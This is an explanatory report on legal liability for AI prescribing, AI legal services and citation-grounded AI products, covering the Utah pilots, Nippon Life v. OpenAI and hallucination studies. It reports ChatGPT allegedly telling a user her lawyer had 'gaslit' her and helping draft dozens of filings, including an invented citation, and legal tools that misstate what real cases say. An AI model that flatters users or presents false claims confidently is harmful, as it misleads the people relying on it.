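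Utah normally lets only licensed people prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies testing AI products, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. The AI may not renew controlled drugs, start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

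Another company, Nolla Health, now goes further. Its app can issue adults' first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, using photographs of the face and structured questions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Both companies start with doctors checking everything and then reduce the checking.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne treatments) |
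|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, every renewal | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Doctor reviews only a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Reviewed weekly |

Doctronic's first stage is taking longer than the agreement suggests. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in total, before moving on. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 between January and September, citing data that Doctronic gave the state. At that pace, the first stage would take almost three years, longer than the agreement can last.

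### A prescriber in name only

Each renewal still names a doctor as the prescriber. But Utah's licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors who only lend their names to the AI's renewals, without direct contact with the patient or another clinician. It has also agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company keeps to the agreement. In the later stages, a patient could therefore have a prescription in the name of a doctor who never read it and whom the licensing authorities would not discipline for it.

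Under the agreement, patients can still seek compensation from Doctronic through any legal remedy. The company is responsible for monitoring the service and must cover the state's losses from claims. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The company is therefore the responsible entity, and it answers to the civil courts and to a state office that can cancel the pilot at any time, but not to a professional tribunal.

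Doctronic's terms of service make it harder for an injured patient to bring a claim. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello's concern that the terms disclaim liability for harm. Nonalgorithmic summarises an August 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found that the terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. American courts often refuse to let medical providers contract out of liability for negligence, so some of these clauses might fail, but a patient would have to go to court to find out. The State of Utah's undated presentation *Healthcare AI* lists changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements.

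Suppose the pilot reaches its last stage and the AI handles a blood thinner renewal for a woman whose kidneys have weakened since her last appointment. The original drug list included two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. She feels well, and her truthful answers raise no concern. Jaiswal and colleagues note that public materials do not show that the system can see laboratory results. The AI renews the old dose, and she has a serious bleed.

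If her own doctor had done this, she could have sued the doctor and complained to the medical board. Here the board's complaint process would not cover the named prescriber, and the pharmacist saw a routine repeat of a familiar dose. She would have to claim against Doctronic, perhaps before a private arbitrator, and prove that a careful prescriber would have wanted a recent blood test. The agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it, although Doctronic has promised to log every decision for review. She might still collect, since the company has insurance, but no individual's licence would be at risk if the renewal was careless.

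### What the first nine months can prove

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians checked every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

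The company publicises the 97% agreement rate, but its method could only raise that rate, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Of every 100 renewals that the AI recommended, the first physician questioned nine, and the second sided with the AI on about six of those. Nonalgorithmic reports that by September both physicians had disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns.

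The system also seems cautious. Physicians agreed with 69% of its decisions to refer a case instead of renewing it, and considered the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, which would reduce its safety margin.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, but even if nobody was harmed in 600 renewals, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 200. Doctors were also still approving renewals about seven months into the pilot, so the record cannot show how safe the AI would be alone. The state is now reviewing the company's figures with ten volunteer clinicians.

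In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), who had not been consulted before the pilot launched, asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason to continue the first stage, but it would not justify the later ones.

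The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. One reason is that a physician who reviews only what the AI collected will miss any laboratory result that the AI missed. Ordinary renewals are a low standard for comparison, however. Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the AI's access to records with the information that prescribers routinely have. A fair trial would compare harm among patients who use the AI with harm among patients who get ordinary human renewals and among those who run out of their medicine.

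### Shared liability and a federal bill

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who runs the industry group Coalition for Health AI, said in October that Utah was considering shared liability. He saw Doctronic's insurance as a sign that technology companies might accept some of the responsibility that now falls on healthcare providers in most states. The American Medical Association wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. For an AI that renews prescriptions on its own, that is usually the company, which is close to the view of the prescribers LaRocco and colleagues surveyed.

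Utah has not said how it would divide the loss. The state's presentation to its medical board lists several possible ways to regulate medical AI in the long run, including physician supervision and a licence modelled on a doctor's, with a "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

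A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill would not settle who is liable for a bad prescription, so state law would still have to decide whether it was the developer, the clinic or somebody else.

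The Utah pilots also remain subject to federal law, since a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's product may be a medical device needing FDA review, and questioned whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen has criticised the FDA's inaction and wants Utah to suspend its prescription pilots.

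### Garfield AI, a regulated law firm

England has allowed an AI-based legal service without waiving the rules on who is responsible. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims process, from the reminder letter to the trial documents. A letter can cost as little as £2, which makes it worthwhile for businesses to chase debts too small to justify a solicitor's ordinary fees.

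The firm has named solicitors who are accountable for what the system produces. It must carry the same compulsory insurance as other law firms, which for a limited company means at least £3 million of cover per claim. The regulator also examined how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The AI needs the client's approval before each step. It cannot propose case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations.

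A Garfield client therefore has much the same protection as a client of any other small firm. The client can sue the firm, and the regulator can discipline its solicitors. In Utah, the equivalent would be a doctor who could still be disciplined for any renewal issued in their name.

Supervision is the weak point, because the real control that *Mazur* requires becomes harder to maintain as a cheap service takes on more cases. Restricting the AI to small debts and simple steps makes testing and sampling a more plausible substitute for reading everything. Garfield's clients are businesses, but the person who receives the claim may be an individual with no lawyer and no contract with the firm.

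### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

General chatbots give legal help without a regulated firm behind them. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over help ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024. This account is Nippon's, as told by Kalish (2026) in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

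A year after settling, Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that the release she had signed ruled it out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The court denied it on 13 February 2025, according to the National Law Review, but she had started another lawsuit the day before. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in one case. Kalish puts the total across two lawsuits at more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation.

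Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, aided an abuse of the court process and practised law without a licence. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

Every American state restricts who may practise law. Definitions vary, but courts often ask whether someone applied legal knowledge to another person's particular circumstances rather than supplying general information or a blank form. People may represent themselves, but in Kalish's view an unlicensed friend who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would be breaking the law. He points out that Nippon relies on the older of two relevant Illinois statutes, which was written for unlicensed individuals. The other, a 1917 act that forbids corporations to provide legal services, seems a better fit, but Nippon did not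 plead it.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argues that ChatGPT predicts sequences of words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Yet it also describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to benefit from two incompatible positions.

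Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argues that OpenAI showed its intent through how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cites Gervais and Nay's experiments on purposeful behaviour in AI agents, and OpenAI's own report on a security incident, which described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that what matters is whether the AI desired the outcome.

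Nippon's focus on the company is the stronger part of its reply, because what OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do and what OpenAI knew can be examined without deciding what ChatGPT intended. But knowing in general that people use a chatbot for legal work is very different from intending to break a particular settlement. The unlicensed practice claim may not require proof of such intent, so it matters more to other AI companies. The case was still pending in October 2026.

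The case is an odd test of a law meant to protect clients, because the claimant is the client's opponent. Dela Torre may have lost more than anyone. Rule 11 made her accountable for whatever she filed, and a lawyer who had encouraged her would have been accountable too.

### When no doctor stands between the warning and the patient

The other kind of claimant is a user who says the advice hurt them. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he says the advice led him to delay seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He will have to prove that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

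The manufacturer might have had a defence if a doctor had stood between the product and the patient. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, a company that makes a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The reasoning is that patients cannot get the product without the doctor, who knows them and can weigh the risks. A vendor selling diagnostic software to hospitals could argue for similar treatment, because a clinician decides what to do with each result.

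That reasoning fails when no clinician decides for the individual patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man developed polio after taking a vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor was weighing the risk for each of them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, likewise requires a direct warning when the manufacturer has reason to know that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

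On this logic, a company whose chatbot gives medical advice to the public cannot rely on a doctor to pass on its warnings. Warning users directly is easy but may achieve little, because a warning doesn't supply the professional judgement needed to use it. A doctor who reads that a system misses blood clots can look for the signs, but a user who reads that ChatGPT makes mistakes still cannot tell whether a particular answer is one of them, especially if the answer is worded confidently.

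Utah's pilot complicates the doctrine for drug manufacturers too. If a manufacturer sends prescribers a new safety warning after a patient's first prescription, and Doctronic's AI then renews the drug, the manufacturer could argue that it had warned the prescriber. Doctronic would have to explain why its system did not act on the warning. A court might instead hold that software cannot be a learned intermediary and expect the manufacturer to warn the patient as well. Mello told Stanford Law School that courts have not worked out liability for this kind of AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

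### Laws against AI therapists and false credentials

Some states have passed laws on AI therapy rather than wait for the courts. In August 2025, Illinois barred anyone from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as keeping notes, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year that bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.

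California takes a narrower approach. Since January 2026 it has banned AI products from using titles, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot can still discuss a rash if it does not pose as a dermatologist. New York legislators have been advancing a bill that would prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

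A ban mainly lets a regulator fine someone, so a person harmed by an illegal AI therapist still needs the right to sue. Bans on false credentials also do nothing about bad advice from a chatbot that says it is not a doctor, as most general chatbots do.

### Protection or a locked door?

The case for licensing is that clients cannot judge everything for themselves. When the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a legal document signed by an unlicensed agent in *Robb v. Smith* (1841), it said the rule protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Kalish contrasts this with states that let almost anyone practise law, such as New Hampshire, which in 1842 gave the right to every citizen over 21. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, makes a similar argument today. Speaking for himself, he said that when he sees patients after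 six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

Licensing also keeps out competitors. Lawyers had a commercial interest in restricting the practice of law when corporations began doing legal work in the late 1800s. Many people never hire a professional because of the price. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves. Most of them would probably have no help without a chatbot.

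American courts have been reluctant to relax the rules for these people. Upsolve, a New York non-profit, wanted to train non-lawyer volunteers to advise people sued over debts, and a federal judge allowed it in 2022 on free speech grounds. In 2025 an appeals court set that ruling aside and told the judge to reconsider the state's restrictions under a less demanding test.

The access argument is weak in the case of Dela Torre, who had a lawyer and, on Nippon's account, got the right answer from him. It is much stronger for a patient in a rural county who is about to run out of blood pressure tablets, or a small business owed £300. Doctronic and Garfield both serve such people for a few dollars or pounds, and both have an insured company that can be sued. A general chatbot helps far more people with a far wider range of problems, but its maker denies that it is practising law or medicine.

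## Does citing sources make an AI product safe to rely on?

Vendors who sell AI products to law firms and hospitals often promise to cite the case or guideline behind each answer, which a general chatbot may not do. In 2024 LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination usually means a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the LexisNexis product and two competing ones in *Hallucination-Free?*. The LexisNexis links led to real documents, but the answers sometimes misstated what those documents said.

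### From question to citation

A grounded AI product typically works in four steps:

1. It turns the user's question into a search. Some products look for passages that share the question's words. Others convert the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and look for the closest match.
2. It retrieves the best matches and ranks them, sometimes filtering them by court or date.
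3. It gives the top few passages to a language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, like a student in an open-book exam.
4. It attaches citations, either while the model writes or afterwards, by matching finished sentences to documents.

An AI product's search can return the wrong passage. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the search matched the word "judge" and a party named Luther.

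An AI product that cites sources can also return outdated law. When asked about the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI described the test as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The answer cited a later case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, that had described the old test. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so LexisNexis's citation checker marked it with a positive symbol. Checking the status of the case was therefore not enough to show that the rule it described was obsolete.

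A model can misdescribe a document even when it has the right one. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a lender does not recover part of the money from a fraudulent loan just by taking back the collateral. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research gave the opposite holding. In another answer, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's ruling.

Some claims have no support anywhere, such as the Westlaw product's description of a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. The product also repeated a statement from an overruled Missouri case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations in a second pass and left out any case that carried a warning flag. If so, a safeguard against bad law removed the reader's best clue that the statement came from an overruled case.

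Finally, the right source may be missing from the collection, and a search engine will still return whatever is closest. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do in that situation. Each of 5,314 test items contained a passage in which a court cited a case, with the description of what that case decided blanked out. Models had to choose the missing description from a list or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

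Six general models wrongly picked a description in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models would probably do better. But vendors that process large numbers of documents have a reason to use cheap models. Demir also cites a 2026 study in which most models struggled in the same way with medical questions.

### What the 2024 test measured

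Magesh and colleagues graded answers separately for correctness and groundedness, because an answer can be right and still cite the wrong source. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of yes that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is correct and grounded. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is correct but misgrounded. If it cites nothing, it is correct but ungrounded.

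The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if its key claims had no citations or the product declined to answer. LexisNexis had promised only that each link would lead to a real document. The researchers point out that a product could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

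They asked the products 202 questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. The last column of the table below leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

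Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall error rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it failed to answer many questions. It searched only practice guides written by the company's lawyers, not cases. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or cited sources that didn't support them.

Many of the questions were deliberately awkward, with mistaken premises or recently overturned law, so a lawyer's ordinary questions might produce fewer errors, but error rates were also high on general legal research questions. The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a new version before the study came out, and the Westlaw product appears to have run on GPT-4, which is several generations old. The figures are therefore evidence of how these products fail, but they don't establish how often today's versions do.

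*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper about measuring citation errors, wrongly describes the 17–33% range as the share of responses with fabricated citations. Most of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe involved real documents.

### How a 1.5% error rate spoils one answer in five

A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tested eight systems that the researchers assembled themselves. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the method described above.) Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and checked whether the evidence supported them.

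The best combination, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made an unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. Systems using Llama 3, a small open model, did so in up to 48% of their answers.

GPT-5's data protection answers averaged about 18 claims, and only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported. If unsupported claims occurred at random, about 76% of answers (0.985^18) would contain none, and roughly 24% would contain at least one, which is close to the observed 20%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either 1.5% or 20%, but a professional who signs the whole answer needs the 20% figure.

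Replacing the keyword search with one based on meaning raised GPT-5's rate on data protection from 20% to 36% but lowered GPT-4's from 31% to 20%. A vendor that upgrades its language model therefore has to test the whole product again. Questions built on a false premise produced many errors. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer errors than those written from a citizen's.

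The paper's numbers are best treated as approximate, because its stricter count includes only claims that the evidence contradicts and so should never exceed the broader count, yet for several systems it does. All four models are also older than those now on sale, but newer models do not always cite better. According to Demir, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024.

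### Real cases, wrong law

Many court decisions on AI errors involve misdescribed sources. Damien Charlotin's list of these decisions had 2,203 matters in October 2026, and Demir counts 933 of them (42%) in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

The Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from his brief but kept the false descriptions is one example. *Leiske v. Kidd* (Will, 2026), the July order requiring him to explain himself, describes one citation in detail. His corrected brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision, for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

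The lawyer had told the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is a real case, but it did not support his arguments. The order also mentions non-existent citations, so the original brief contained that more familiar kind of error too. Brinsa reports that the tool was Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product. Such products show links to sources, which the lawyer may have been able to use to check his citations.

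Products built for lawyers have also caused trouble. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer filed a brief in a drug case that contained inaccurate AI material. One of the judges' first clues was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026). CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform, and its original maker, Casetext, had advertised in 2023 that CoCounsel did not make up facts. The court removed the lawyer from the appeal and refused to pay him for it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

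Judges have also said that a real citation is not enough. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that a competent lawyer must do more than check that the AI's citations "are real and the subject matter roughly on point", as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports.

### Cheaper to check, easier to skip

Citations make checking much faster, because without them a lawyer would have to research every point from scratch. Suppose a lawyer wants to verify an 18-claim answer like GPT-5's. If finding and reading the relevant part of each source takes three minutes, checking the answer takes 54 minutes. If the product opens each source at the right sentence and the comparison takes 30 seconds, checking takes nine minutes. At an error rate of 1.5% per claim, an error appears about once every 3.7 answers, so the lawyer spends about 200 minutes per error found in the first case and 33 in the second.

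But citations also make some errors harder to notice. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, which is how the airline's lawyers caught the problem in *Mata*. A misdescribed real case passes that test, and the link beside it looks like proof. The person checking will also find nothing wrong about 66 times out of 67, and that kind of experience produces automation bias.

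There is some evidence that people seldom open the links. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when Google's results included an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in about 1% of visits. Professionals with a licence at stake presumably check sources more often than someone looking up a recipe, but the court cases show that some do not.

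A practice could give the checking to another AI system. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, allowed to search in many steps, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 55%. If both figures come from the same counts, about six in ten of its warnings were false. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt and, like the other models, struggled with subtle errors.

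A citation checker also needs a complete database. If a real case is missing, the checker may report the citation as invented, which is why *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues that reported error rates depend on the database's coverage. Liu and colleagues note that people without subscriptions to commercial databases, including many who represent themselves, are at a disadvantage in checking citations.

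### When American law asks whether a doctor can check

American law regulates medical software partly according to whether a professional can check the basis for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA to review it as one. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must display or analyse medical information, and must support or advise health professionals rather than patients. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them, according to the statute as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

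The FDA explained how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and what remains unknown.

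The FDA will also consider how much time the clinician has and how automated the software is. A doctor deciding within minutes whether to treat a stroke may not have time to read a citation on the screen. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical, and that the guidance does not address AI specifically or cover tools for patients.

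The grounded product in the dosing example would have a good claim to the exemption because it answers doctors' questions, works from text and shows the guideline. Software that analyses images, such as scans, would not qualify.

This test is weak because it depends on what the software is designed to allow, not on what doctors do, so a vendor can satisfy it with a link that nobody opens. Where the exemption applies, the doctor's review replaces the regulator's, and the trials with planted errors suggest that doctors often miss mistakes even when they are free to reject the advice.

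### What a vendor should build

The failures above suggest that showing the exact source passage next to each claim would probably do the most to make a grounded product easier to check and answer for. Ordinary software should copy any quotation directly from the source instead of letting the model write it. That would have prevented the invented quotations in the Delaware brief, though not the false description of *Perconti*. A reader who saw the passage beside that description could have spotted the mismatch in seconds.

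Each cited passage also needs a date, a version and a status. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation supports a legal claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. A clinical product needs similar labels, such as the guideline's publisher, its edition and the patients it covers. In the dosing example, the word "superseded" should have appeared in the answer. When a source has lost its authority, the product should flag this rather than drop the citation. It should also check the older cases that a cited passage relies on.

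A product should also be able to report that it found nothing, and give the collection and dates it searched. A product that can do this will sometimes report nothing when an answer exists. Jev, the most cautious model in Demir's test, is one of a new class of cheap models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. It wrongly picked a description in 30% of the items that had no right answer, and it answered "none" in 26% of the items that had one.

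Demir got better results by pairing two models and accepting an answer only when they agreed. Per 1,000 items, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone made 184 wrong citations and sent 30 items to a person unnecessarily. Adding a second model cut the wrong citations to 94 but raised the unnecessary reviews to 127. The lawyer therefore does 97 extra lookups to avoid 90 wrong citations, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an extra lookup. Demir thinks the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should decide how cautious the product is, since an appeal brief and a first draft carry different risks.

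Citations cannot show what an answer leaves out, such as a case that goes against the client. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a design that flags omissions and unsupported claims for the person checking a summary.

Vendors should publish error rates for each task, since a product that summarises cases well may be poor at answering questions about recent changes in the law. They should report error rates for whole answers as well as single claims, how often the product declines to answer, and which version was tested. Independent testers also need access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues and gave them access to its Westlaw product only after they had published their first results. Ehrenfeld warns doctors in an undated column, *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to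 trust it*, that relying on tools whose developers disclose little will probably increase their risk of liability.

Finally, the product should keep a log of the question, the passages it retrieved, the answer, and the versions of the model and collection it used. The Delaware judge could have found answers to many questions about the brief in such a log. The log would contain confidential information about clients or patients, so the practice needs to control who can read it. A record of which sources the user opened can protect a doctor who checked the guideline and expose one who did not, so some customers may prefer a product that doesn't keep one.

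## How do product law, contracts and insurance divide the loss?

A log showing that a doctor never opened the cited guideline may help a patient win a claim against the clinic. After the clinic pays the patient, the same log can also determine the outcome of a dispute between the clinic and the vendor whose product gave the wrong answer. The clinic might sue the vendor for breach of contract, or ask a court to order the vendor to contribute to the payment because it also caused the harm. The clinic might also have an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover its losses. The vendor usually drafts the contract, which can restrict all of these claims.

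### What vendors' terms provide

Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer at Holland & Knight, says that many vendor contracts require a physician to sign off on the AI's recommendations and include broad disclaimers of liability (Shryock, 2026, *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*). Published terms for legal and general AI products are much the same.

The general terms of Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw, make customers solely responsible for reviewing output and for any decision they base on it. OpenAI's terms of use effective December 2024 told users to check answers for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. After an error, a vendor can use such a clause to argue that the customer broke the contract by failing to check.

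OpenAI also supplied its service "as is", which disclaims any warranty (a promise about quality). If a vendor has promised nothing about accuracy, a wrong answer may not breach the contract.

If a vendor breaches its contract, a cap limits what the customer can recover. LexisNexis's general terms for its online services limit most claims to the customer's direct losses or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI's 2024 terms set the limit at 12 months' fees or $100, whichever was greater, so a lawyer paying $20 a month could have claimed at most $240. The cap is based on subscription fees rather than the potential harm, which depends on what the customer used the answer for.

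An indemnity can protect either the AI developer or its customer. Since 2023 OpenAI has promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over its models' output, and other developers make similar promises. For other claims, OpenAI's 2024 terms of use required a business to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over the business's use of the service. Under those terms, a law firm whose client sued OpenAI over bad advice would have had to pay OpenAI's legal bill.

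Practices with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms. Silverboard recommends warranties that the vendor will keep testing its product for accuracy and bias, report problems, and comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A clinic with such a warranty has a claim if the vendor knew a guideline was out of date and didn't report it. He also says 85% of investment in health care AI goes to startups, so even a generous indemnity may be worthless by the time a patient wins a judgment.

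The vendor has its own contract with the model developer. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes that a developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular use of its model and make that customer responsible for testing and oversight. If a vendor's promises to clinics go further than the developer's promises to the vendor, the vendor must cover the difference.

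Courts do not enforce every contract term that limits liability. In England, a business that relies on its standard terms to limit liability usually has to show that the limit is reasonable. The ban on excluding liability for death or injury does not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them will bear that loss in the end, as the Court of Appeal held in *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987). American courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, though many will not do so when the vendor was grossly negligent.

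### The HeartWise licence

The patient never signed the clinic's contract with the vendor, so the cap does not limit what the patient can claim directly from the vendor. The contract can still affect whether that claim succeeds.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a young man with a family history of heart defects was screened at an Alabama clinic that used HeartWise's software. His results came back normal, and he died soon afterwards. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court did not hold the developer liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. An agreement between two businesses could not have waived the patient's rights, so the licence presumably mattered as evidence that the doctors, not HeartWise, had undertaken to diagnose him.

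The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, but vendors elsewhere can copy the licence. A product that leaves the medical decision to a doctor may already avoid FDA review, and the vendor can use the same reasoning against a patient's claim. That argument is fair if the doctor could have caught the error, but much weaker if the doctor had 30 seconds for each scan. The licence does not show how long the doctor had.

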